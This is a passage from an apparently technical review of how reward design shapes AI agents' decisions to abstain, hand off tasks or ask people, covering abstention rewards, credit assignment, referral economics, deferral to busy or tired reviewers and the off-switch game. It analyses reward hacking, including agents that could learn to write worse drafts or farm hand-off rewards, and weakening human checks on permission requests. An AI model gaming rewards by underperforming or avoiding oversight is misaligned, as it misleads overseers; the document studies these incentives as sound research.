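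Both rewards in the mixture matter. When all questions in the first stage used the new reward, Llama answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the half-and-half mixture. When they all used the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

The next table compares the full method with TruthRL's reward and a plain right-or-wrong reward on Natural Questions.

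| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *KARL* | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, only a prompt | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
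| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *KARL* | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

*KARL* gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. With Llama, it answers 13 more questions per hundred, and the increase in right answers is about 60% of the increase in questions answered. With Qwen, it answers about 34 more, and the share is 43%. If a receiver could answer these extra questions with a 90% chance of success at a price of 0.2, handing them off would be worth 0.7 each, and TruthRL, which answers fewer questions itself, would be better for both models. *KARL* is better when help is weak, expensive or unavailable.

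The reward explains part of this. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right and seven other attempts all give answers. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven fail and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2 × (1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering earns an average of 2p − 1. Abstaining therefore earns more only when p is below about 0.2, whereas TruthRL's threshold is 0.5. Comparing more attempts lowers the threshold further. An agent with this reward would keep many tasks it will probably get wrong.

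*TIAR* also adjusts the reward for abstaining to the group's results, but found that changing the reward itself weakens the training signal from right answers. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12 under TruthRL's reward. One in six attempts to answer succeeded, so *TIAR*'s formula raises the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.67. This increases the average and spread of the group's rewards, and the right answer's advantage falls to 1.54. In a test, changing the reward this way lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. *TIAR* therefore adjusts only the abstentions' advantages, after GRPO has calculated them. But the adjustment is largest in groups where every answer is wrong, so it strengthens the push toward abstaining in the groups that *KARL* identifies as the cause of the trap.

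### What each remedy fixes and costs

A remedy for reward hacking has to change which behavior earns the most reward. To fix collapse, training has to keep the model trying the alternatives or remove the option it collapses into. The table compares the main remedies by their effect on accuracy.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start examples | The model never tries one of its options | From −3 to +36 points in Gul and colleagues' nine comparisons |
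| Charge relative to the best attempt | Avoidable help | From −3 to +1 points against free search, with the strict discount and a warm start |
| Fading payment | Too few hand-offs early, farming later | No separate measurement for Kimi K2.5 |
| Budget | Unlimited requests for help | Depends on the size of the budget |
| *KARL*'s reward and two stages | The abstention trap | With Llama, 8 points above TruthRL and 14 below a right-or-wrong reward |
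| Confidence report with a fixed rule | Collapse into abstaining | About −1 point on HotPotQA for Damani and colleagues' method |

Gul and colleagues used only 1,000 warm-start examples per question set, and these prevented all three collapses into never searching. They did not help with the perfect helper, even though every run with that helper had a warm start. Showing the model both options at the start isn't enough if one soon earns more reward on nearly every question.

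Penalizing help relative to the best attempt avoids penalizing necessary help, but whether help was necessary is judged from a few attempts. Lucky guesses can therefore make useful help look avoidable, as they did in Jayarao and colleagues' translation experiments.

A hand-off reward that fades during training addresses both problems, since it encourages hand-offs early and later stops rewarding needless ones. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the amount of parallel work kept rising during training along with accuracy, which suggests that the task results came to reinforce the habit. But Zhang notes that Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the method. *AgentAsk* (2025) uses a similar schedule for questions between agents, first rewarding individual questions and then gradually giving more weight to whether the whole task succeeds.

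A budget limits the harm from over-deferral but doesn't teach the agent which requests matter. *PACT* (2026) limits how many questions a household robot can ask each day and also rewards it for choosing well. If c is the penalty for asking, a necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one earns −c. Staying silent earns 1 if no question was needed and −1 if one was. Asking therefore earns more on average when the probability that a question is needed is above (1 + c) / 3, or 40% for a penalty of 0.2. The limit applies only when the robot is in use, so a robot that uses up its questions early has to guess for the rest of the day. A limit also doesn't help with an agent that never asks.

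Che and colleagues favor the last remedy in the table, which is the third approach to hand-offs. The model has no option to abstain during training, so it cannot learn to abstain on everything. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration while also raising the share of questions answered. The remedy prevents collapse only when a rule can make the decision from a confidence score. An agent that must choose what to ask, or how to divide a task among several receivers, still has to learn by trying.

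## Who earns the credit when another party does the work?

Under a joint-result reward, the agent earns the full point when a receiver gets the task right, minus a deduction for the help. It earns the same amount whether or not it would have succeeded alone. Deciding how much credit each decision or party deserves for a result is called credit assignment.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays the agent only for the change that its decision made:

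difference reward = result with the hand-off − result without it

In the running example, handing off is worth 0.7 after the deduction for help and attempting is worth 0.4, so the hand-off earns the difference, 0.3. On the easier task, where the agent's own chance of success is 0.8, the hand-off earns −0.1. Attempting earns 0 on both tasks because it is the baseline.

For any one task, this reward favors the same choice as the joint result, since it subtracts the same amount from both options. The subtraction matters when training compares decisions across tasks, or when several agents share one result and some contribute little. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning for another, the Solver, which gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward depends on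 the joint result minus the result when the Solver works alone, so the Thinker earns nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway.

This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models in the main experiment, compared with giving both models the same reward. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a small set of competition problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. The method also used more computation because it had to grade the Solver's solo answers.

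Difference rewards can add up to more than the result itself. In the running example, ignoring the price of help, removing the receiver lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4, so the receiver's difference reward is 0.5. Removing the agent lowers the chance to 0, because nobody passes the task on, so the agent's is 0.9. The two rewards total 1.4. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes Shapley values as a generalization of this kind of comparison. They average each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join, which here gives the agent 0.65 and the receiver 0.25, for a total of 0.9. Training doesn't need rewards that add up to the result, however, since a trainer can give two models a full point each.

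### When the agent's own skill is the baseline

A difference reward can favor an agent that is worse at the task. Suppose the receiver succeeds 90% of the time and handing off carries no penalty. An agent that would succeed 60% of the time alone earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for handing off. If its own success rate falls to 30%, the same hand-off earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, twice as much, even though the user gets the same result.

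How the trainer measures the baseline affects whether an agent learns to write worse drafts. The risk is greatest when the agent drafts an answer before handing the task off, and its reward is the final answer's score minus the draft's. If the final answer is right, the agent earns 1 after a wrong draft but 0 after a right one. Training then reinforces everything the agent wrote in the attempt with the higher reward, including the wrong draft.

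Li and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline does not bias training if the baseline doesn't depend on what the agent did in the attempt being scored. A baseline taken from a draft in that same attempt breaks this condition. Using a separate attempt meets the condition, but a developer who compares versions of the agent by average credit would still prefer the less capable one.

The trainer can remove the gain by freezing the baseline, which means measuring the agent's own chance of success once, before training, and using that number throughout. The table assumes a frozen baseline of 0.6, which the trainer subtracts from the result of either choice.

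| Agent's current chance alone | Hand-off, current baseline | Hand-off, frozen baseline | Attempt, frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the frozen baseline, getting worse no longer pays, and getting better raises the reward for attempting.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward for hand-offs works only if the trainer also subtracts it from the reward for attempts. *ToolVision* (2026) describes a model that can use tools to inspect images. Before reinforcement learning, the designers compared the model's results with and without tools on each question and set a fixed bonus for it. A correct answer that used a tool without errors earns an extra 0.5 if the measured benefit was strong, 0.2 if it was weak and nothing otherwise. The model can't increase these bonuses by getting worse, but they can become outdated.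 If it later learns to answer a "strong" question correctly 90% of the time with or without a tool, using the tool still earns an average of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, compared with 0.9 for answering alone.

Some evidence suggests that access to help does not by itself erode an agent's skill. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compared models trained with and without an image-cropping tool, all rewarded only for the final answer. When tested without the tool, the two groups were nearly equally accurate. The experiment did not use a difference reward, so it doesn't test the incentive to get worse.

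Describing a tool but forbidding its use lowered one model's accuracy by 5.8% and another's by 13.0%, compared with not mentioning the tool. A baseline measured with the tool described but forbidden would therefore give the tool too much credit, because recovering from that drop would count as part of the tool's benefit.

### Estimating the result of the other choice

An agent either attempts a task or hands it off, so each output shows the result of only one choice. The simplest solution is to compare attempts and hand-offs within a group of outputs. In the earlier group of twenty, the ten hand-offs averaged 0.7 and the ten attempts 0.4, which gives the correct difference of 0.3. Real groups are noisier. With ten of each, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single group could easily show no benefit from handing off. Training therefore has to average over many tasks.

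Some of this noise comes from events that neither choice controls, such as a website that happens to be down. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this noise by giving both choices the same random events. Luck that affects both results equally then cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers have long used this technique in simulations, but it works only if the trainer can repeat the environment's random events.

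Another method is to go back to the decision and try something else from the same starting point. For the orchestrator *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) replace either both the intermediate goal and the plan for reaching it, or only the plan. They choose the branching points at random. This matters because, as *Same Luck, Different Choice* notes, earlier work found that choosing branches based on the results so far can bias the comparison.

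When Liu and colleagues replaced these branches with independent attempts, scores fell by 3.5 points on mathematics, 4.2 on simulated household and shopping tasks, and 4.2 on research questions. The score per token, with tokens weighted by price, was 62–74% of the full system's. The orchestrator also learned to match receivers to tasks. With training, the share of calls it sent to the cheaper of its two receivers rose from 59% to 75% on MATH-500, but fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks in ALFWorld, as more calls went to the stronger receiver.

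These comparisons are easier to interpret if the receivers aren't learning too, because otherwise a better result may come from a better receiver rather than a better hand-off. Moonshot AI therefore froze the sub-agents while training Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, and treated their answers as outside information, like search results. *Kimi K2.5* explains that some sub-agents can do badly even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong. To save computation, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

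Frozen receivers can't learn to handle the requests that the agent learns to write. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, add that the developer may later use the newly trained model as both orchestrator and sub-agent, so the orchestrator would work with sub-agents that differ from those it trained with.

### Saved answers and a fee for each pass

If a few fixed receivers handle a fixed set of questions, the trainer can record every receiver's answer in advance, which provides the complete records that the deferral loss requires. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *History Matters* for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their three solvers were the expensive Nemotron 3 Ultra, the cheaper Llama 3.2 3B and the cheapest, Llama 3.2 1B. They trained only a coordinator, which could let the first solver answer, pass the question to the second,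 or pass it on again to the third.

Each pass adds a fee equal to 5% of what the solver that finally answers charges. If the third solver charges 1 cent, a question that reaches it costs 1.1 cents. The reward is:

reward = correctness − 100 × (solver's charge + fees)

Leaving a question unsolved after three tries loses another point. The table gives results for batches of 32 questions, with costs based on the experiment's made-up prices.

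| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest solver | 97.1% | $0.063 |
| Pass questions down the chain | 98.2% | $0.033 |

The coordinator relied mostly on the middle solver and almost never used the weakest. Its accuracy was probably higher because it could try a different solver after a wrong answer, whereas trying the strongest solver again would only retrieve the same saved answer. Outside training, there would be no answer key to show when a second try was necessary. The lower cost is the more useful result, but the experiment doesn't show how much the fee contributed to it, because every main comparison used the same rate.

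Lu and colleagues then let any solver pass a question to any other and allowed several to answer at once. This gave the coordinator 189 combinations of actions instead of three routes. It scored 96.1% at $0.043 per batch, while the chain coordinator scored 98.6% at $0.024 on the same questions. The larger system could have routed questions the same way as the chain, so it probably did worse because it had more options to learn.

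A fee discourages needless passes but gives the receiver no reason to accept the work. In a separate experiment, two agents took turns deciding whether to help each other. Each time one helped, the helper lost 1 point and the other agent gained 100. Each agent learned only from its own reward, and both learned never to help. Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of virtual money, which it could pay to the other for help. The agents learned to pass the money back and forth, helped on every turn and earned 990 points each. The rules required a paid agent to help, so the agents did not have to learn to keep their promises.

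### One reward for the whole team

A trainer can also give the whole team one reward instead of dividing the credit. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, did this with three agents, all run by the same 9-billion-parameter model. One agent receives a question but has no search tool, so it asks two helpers. One can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper may search or answer from memory, and marks its answer as confident or uncertain. The first agent then gives the final answer. The team's reward is the quality of that answer minus a small penalty for each search.

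The team does better if its members know their limits, even though the reward has no term for honesty. Suppose one helper searches Wikipedia and finds the right answer to a question 80% of the time, while another searches PubMed and finds it 30% of the time. A guess from memory is also right 30% of the time. If only the Wikipedia helper searches and answers confidently, the team is right 80% of the time. If both do, the agent choosing between their answers can't tell which to trust, and the team's chance falls to 55%. The PubMed helper therefore earns more by admitting that it is unsure.

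Eisenstein and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of this game, in which a helper that searches has a penalty deducted from its own reward. If one helper's search is clearly better and improves on guessing by more than the penalty, the only stable outcome is for that helper to search. If both searches are about equally good and well worth the penalty, there are two stable outcomes, and each helper earns more in the one where the other searches. Team rewards therefore teach this skill best when the helpers know different things.

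In training, the researchers sampled 32 conversations for each question and grouped them by their sequence of actions. They chose the sequence with the best average reward, then trained the model on the best conversation that used that sequence. This makes the agents less likely to learn a bad habit from a single lucky guess.

Each helper was tested alone on PopQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The score measures how many words the helper's answer shares with the correct one.

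| Helper | Searched, untrained | Searched, trained | Score, untrained | Score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.5% | 48.0% | 0.338 | 0.321 |
| PubMed | 97.7% | 19.1% | 0.112 | 0.235 |

The PubMed helper's score doubled because it stopped searching medical papers for answers they did not contain. The Wikipedia helper made half as many searches and lost little accuracy.

The incentive for honesty weakened in another version, where the first agent could see which helper had sent each answer. It could then trust the Wikipedia helper on general questions regardless of the helper's stated confidence, so stated confidence had less effect on the reward. The trained model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether it was right.

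### The economics of referrals

Lawyers, doctors and consultants face a similar problem when a colleague would serve a client better. In *Referrals*, Garicano and Santos (2004) model this problem by assuming that only the person who first examines a case knows its value, and that nobody can observe how hard someone else works on it.

Suppose a valuable case brings in 50 if a junior lawyer handles it and 100 if a senior one does. An ordinary case brings in 20 either way, and the senior lawyer has better uses for the time. The junior lawyer should therefore pass on only the valuable cases. But if the senior lawyer pays a fixed price of 30 per case, the junior lawyer will keep the valuable cases, which are worth 50, and pass on the ordinary ones, which are worth only 20. At a price of 60, the junior lawyer will pass on both kinds. If three quarters of cases are ordinary, the average case is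 worth only 40 to the senior lawyer, who will refuse to pay 60.

Garicano and Santos prove that no fixed price leads to the right referrals from less skilled to more skilled people. A fixed price can work when the more skilled person makes the referral, because a senior lawyer wants to keep the valuable cases and pass on the ordinary ones, which is also the best way to divide them.

Sharing the income corrects the junior lawyer's choice of which cases to refer. If the junior lawyer gets 60% of the income from a referred case, a valuable case earns them 60 when referred and 50 when kept, while an ordinary one earns them 12 when referred and 20 when kept. But the senior lawyer now keeps only 40%, so has less reason to work hard, and can blame a poor result on a weak case. If the lower effort reduces the income from a valuable case to 40, the junior lawyer's share falls to 24, and keeping the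 case is better again. In the model, this problem grows with the value of the case, so the market fails for the cases where a referral matters most.

A partnership can do better by also taking a share of the income from cases that lawyers keep. If the junior lawyer has to give up half of that income, keeping a valuable case earns them only 25. A 30% share of the 100 is then enough to encourage a referral, and it leaves the senior lawyer 70%. The junior lawyer still earns more by keeping an ordinary case, 10 rather than 6. But they have less reason to work hard on the cases they keep.

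Real firms have struggled with this balance. One common system for law firms allocates 60% of income for work done, 30% for bringing in business and 10% for profit. The accounting firm Andersen originally shared all income equally between its auditors and consultants. The auditors readily passed on consulting work, but the consultants had little reward for doing it well. In 1988 the firm separated the two incomes, except that the more profitable side transferred 15% to the other. The auditors began to keep consulting work for themselves, and ten years later the consultants asked an arbitrator to split the firm.

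A fixed reward for each hand-off resembles the fixed price in Garicano and Santos's model, since neither depends on how much better the receiver would do. Rewarding the agent for the joint result resembles income sharing, but avoids some of its drawbacks. In their model, the two parties have to divide the income from a case, whereas a trainer can reward both in full for the same success. A smaller reward also doesn't make a frozen model or a database perform worse. These drawbacks return when the receiver is a person or another company's agent that depends on its share of the income.

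### The brief and the blame

The receiver's chance of success also depends on what the agent tells it. In Wu and colleagues' LEAD-RL method, a main agent sends research questions to sub-agents with a short brief. Each brief contains a limited objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still to satisfy, so the sub-agent doesn't need the whole history. The sub-agent returns a report with its findings, sources and remaining doubts.

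Both roles use the same model and learn together, so assigning blame is a practical problem. A shared reward would discourage an excellent report when the team fails and encourage a misleading one when the team succeeds. Wu and colleagues therefore have another language model label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. They give this judge the correct answer, the brief, the report and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer. The label limits how much the team's result counts toward the sub-agent's reward.

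The table shows the effect when one of four attempts at a question succeeds. The advantages do not include a further adjustment for the number of sub-agents.

| Report | Advantage if the team succeeds | Advantage if the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

Wu and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. The table reports critical steps, which Moonshot also counted for Kimi K2.5.

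| Training | Accuracy | Steps per question | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, sub-agents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, credit limited by label | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

The gain in accuracy is small, and both simpler forms of reinforcement learning did worse than imitation. The drop in steps is more striking, because the reward did not penalize steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the main agent from repeating searches, but they did not test this. The fall in harmful reports is weaker evidence, because training used the same kind of label.

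The labels don't distinguish a sub-agent's own mistakes from those caused by a poor brief. If a vague brief leads a sub-agent to write a misleading report, the label counts against the sub-agent. The main agent is affected only through the final result, which also depends on all its other decisions. Few methods assign credit more precisely. In a collection of 84 works, Zhang found only one that explicitly estimates the effect of a single message by comparing it with alternatives.

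Removing the sender is a poor way to credit its message because, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows, this measures the value of having the agent there, not the value of the particular message it sent. Suppose a receiver succeeds 90% of the time with a detailed brief, 60% with a vague one and 20% with none. The vague brief earns a credit of 0.4 when compared with no brief, but −0.15 when compared with the average of the two briefs. Removing the sender still ranks the two briefs correctly, but it distorts comparisons with decisions made elsewhere in the task. A trainer can instead replay the saved conversation from the moment of the hand-off with a different brief and the same receiver.

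The main agent should not have the protection that LEAD-RL gives its sub-agents. When a receiver with a 90% chance of success fails, the agent loses 0.2 for a sensible hand-off, but its average reward of 0.7 already includes such failures. If the trainer excused these failures, an unreliable receiver would earn the agent as much as a reliable one, and the agent could not learn to tell them apart.

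## What a hand-off to a person should cost

A person's attention is limited and, unlike a model's tokens, has no published price. Designers either subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each request or set a fixed limit on the number of requests.

### Prices and budgets

Suppose a reviewer would raise the chance of success by 0.5 on two of an agent's ten tasks, by 0.3 on three and by 0.1 on five. With a penalty of 0.2 per request, the agent should hand off the five tasks that gain more than 0.2. With a budget of two requests for every ten tasks, it should hand off only the two that gain the most. If the reviewer would instead add 0.5 on all ten tasks, the agent should hand off all ten under the penalty but could still hand off only two under the budget. A penalty therefore suits a service that can call in more reviewers, and a budget suits one person with fixed hours.

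A budget also implies a price. In the first example, any price between 0.3 and 0.5 leads to the same two hand-offs as the budget. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a general version of this for people and models that should each handle a set share of the tasks. The best policy subtracts a constant, called a shadow price, from each receiver's expected success and gives the task to the receiver with the highest result.

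Nobody knows the shadow prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate them with a counter for each receiver. If a reviewer's share is 10%, her counter rises by 0.9 when she gets a task and falls by 0.1 when she doesn't, but never below zero. Her estimated shadow price is proportional to the counter, so a single hand-off raises it until nine other tasks have gone elsewhere. The shares are targets, not upper limits, so if the model takes more than its 90%, its own counter rises until the reviewer gets some tasks, even if she would do them worse.

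### Searching for a price that fits a budget

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the penalty per request that keeps an agent within its request budget. Their agent is a small language model that does simulated household tasks, some with ambiguous instructions. At each step, it can ask a better-trained model to act in its place. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and loses r for each request.

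They first run the agent on 1,000 training tasks with requests made at random, and record how each step turns out with and without help. For any value of r, a quick calculation on these records then gives the best policy and the number of requests it should make per task. The policy asks when

extra chance of success > r × extra requests

The extra requests include later ones, since asking now may change how much help the agent needs afterwards. If asking raises the chance of success by 0.3 and leads to 1.5 more requests, asking is worthwhile when r is below 0.2. If the policy makes more requests than the budget allows, the researchers raise r and repeat the calculation, which takes minutes and needs no new help. Finally, they train a model to imitate the chosen policy.

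The table shows results on the harder tasks.

| Policy | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 |
| Ask at random on a tenth of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Ask when the estimated chance of success is low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, high r | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained policy, medium r | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, low r | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With one request per task, the trained policy came within five points of constant help. The test had only 40 tasks, so five points is two tasks. Asking whenever success looked unlikely did worse than asking at random. After help briefly improved the situation, the agent would take over, get stuck again, and ask for more help.

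The calculation predicted the number of requests well at the medium penalty (0.8, against an actual 1.0) but not at the low one (1.1, against 2.2). An operator who can allow only a fixed number of requests would therefore need a hard limit as well. The method also needs a lot of help up front. The random runs covered each training task 21 times and asked for help on about half of all steps. That adds up to tens of thousands of requests, which is too many for a person to answer, though a model can.

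### When the person is busy

Asking a person causes more delay when they have a queue, because each new request has to wait and holds up the ones after it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best rule for when a language model should pass a question to an expert who is always right. In its experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question waiting in the queue. The expert finishes a question in 35% of rounds.

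A question that joins behind b others waits (b + 1) / 0.35 − 1 rounds on average, since the expert may finish the first one before the next round starts. If no more questions arrive, the price of help is

c = 0.25 + 0.03 × ((b + 1) / 0.35 − 1)

If the expert is never wrong, the hand-off threshold is 1 − c. The last column shows what an agent with a 50% chance of being right should do.

| Questions already waiting | Price of help, c | Threshold | Best choice at p = 0.5 |
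|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | Hand off |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Hand off |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Hand off |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Attempt |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Attempt |

With three questions waiting, the loss from a hand-off is 0.56, while the average loss from errors in an attempt is 0.5, so the agent should attempt the question even though the expert would certainly get it right. If more questions are on the way, they will have to wait behind this one, so the loss from a hand-off is higher and the agent should switch to attempting when fewer questions are waiting.

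Policies that ignored the expert's queue generally did much worse whenever the expert could fall behind. When the expert answered every question before the next one arrived, ignoring the queue did little harm. A fixed penalty for each hand-off is therefore adequate for a person with spare time but not for one who is often busy.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. On medical exam questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a poor predictor of whether the model was right. A policy that treated this agreement as the true chance of success had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method.

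### When the person gets tired

Fatigue lowers a reviewer's accuracy, q. If q falls from 95% to 60% during a shift and the penalty for a hand-off stays at 0.2, the confidence below which the agent should hand off a task falls from 0.75 to 0.40. The agent should then keep many tasks that it would have handed off at the start of the shift.

Each hand-off also adds to the person's fatigue, which can make them less accurate on later tasks. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to account for this. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines as the number of hand-offs grows. In one set of experiments, the expert's accuracy peaks between 80% and 100% and then falls towards 40–50%. Images that the classifier handles don't tire the expert, so the policy can save the expert's most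 accurate period for hard cases.

During training, the system adjusts two penalties to keep the expert's workload between two limits. The penalty for handing off rises if the policy hands off too much, and a penalty for keeping cases takes effect if it hands off too little. For example, to have the classifier decide about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues set limits of 55% and 65% on the expert's share. They report higher accuracy than earlier deferral methods at every workload on four image datasets.

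Real people's accuracy changes less predictably, and it can recover after a break or improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks whether recent answers were right. Its hand-off threshold therefore falls as the expert tires and rises as the expert recovers.

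They tested it on small photographs, with simulated experts based on the accuracy of three real annotators over time.

| Annotator | Accuracy, ignoring time | Accuracy, tracking the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, and withholding all information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. That information matters more when an expert departs from the usual pattern, but a system that has nearly stopped deferring to a tired expert gets little of it and may not notice when the expert recovers. The records also have a downside for the person, since an employer could use them to monitor individual workers.

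### When the person's answers also train the agent

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a group of agents that work on the same problem over several rounds. In each round, an agent can endorse another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to an expert. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer or a larger one for deferring. Whenever an agent defers, the expert's worked solution also becomes a training example for the agents to imitate.

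The table shows results with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU).

| Training | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, deferred | MMLU, correct | MMLU, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 29% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Reward only | 88.4% | 26% | 70.5% | 15% |
| Reward and the expert's solutions | 89.9% | 17% | 73.6% | 5% |

The reward alone made the agents slightly more selective. Adding the expert's solutions reduced deferral much further while accuracy rose, because the agents could solve more problems themselves. After this training, the underlying model scored 82.1% on GSM8K without help, up from 72.8%.

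When a person's answer teaches the agent something, it helps with later tasks as well as the current one. If the penalty for a request is 0.3 and the lesson adds 0.2 in reward on later tasks, the net penalty is only 0.1. The penalty for asking should therefore be lower early in training and for unfamiliar kinds of problem. Yang and colleagues' reward leaves out this benefit and applies the same penalty to every deferral. Their "human" expert was GPT-4o-mini, which writes out a full solution each time. A busy person might give only the answer, and the agents would learn less from that.

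### When the person knows the goal better

A person can be worth asking even if the agent is better at the task, because the person knows more about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this with a robot that has a plan but is unsure how much its owner would value the result. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or show the plan to the owner and let her veto it. If the robot switches itself off or the owner vetoes the plan, the result is worth 0.

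Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The three options are then worth:

act = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

switch off = 0

ask = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Asking is worth the most because the owner approves the plan only when it is good. In general, if U is the plan's value to her and E stands for the average,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of asking. The owner picks the better of U and 0 in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all cases. The robot therefore gains by asking unless it is certain whether the plan is good or bad. Even if the plan is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9.

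The result assumes that the owner never makes mistakes and that asking her is free. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e and asking costs c, the value of asking in the first example is

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.8 × e − c = 0.6 − 1.4e − c

For the more confident robot, it is 0.9 − 1.1e − c.

| Owner's error rate | First robot, free | First robot, c = 0.2 | Confident robot, free | Confident robot, c = 0.2 |
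|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Value of the best choice without asking | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first robot should ask in every case except the last, where it should switch itself off. The confident robot should act without asking if the owner is wrong 20% of the time. It also never gains by asking if the penalty for asking is 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

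They model human error more realistically by making mistakes less likely when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, the owner has a 73% chance of approving a plan worth +1 and a 12% chance of approving one worth −2, which makes asking worth 0.34 to the first robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how the best strategies change when communication has a cost.

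A designer could make a robot ask its owner more often by making it less sure of the owner's wishes, but too much doubt makes the robot less useful because it can no longer pick good plans. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the incentive to ask comes from a learned reward instead of built-in doubt. Such a reward works only if it measures what the person wanted. If a program checks only whether the agent carried out its instructions, the agent earns nothing extra for discovering that the person would have vetoed the plan.

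### How checking changes as requests multiply

People check less carefully when an agent asks often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

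At these rates, asking can be worse than dropping the plan. In the first off-switch example, suppose the owner approves every good plan but vetoes only 13.6% of bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.864 = −0.09, compared with 0 for dropping the plan. At a veto rate of 5%, it is worth −0.16. She would have to veto at least 25% of bad plans for asking to be worthwhile, even if asking took none of her time.

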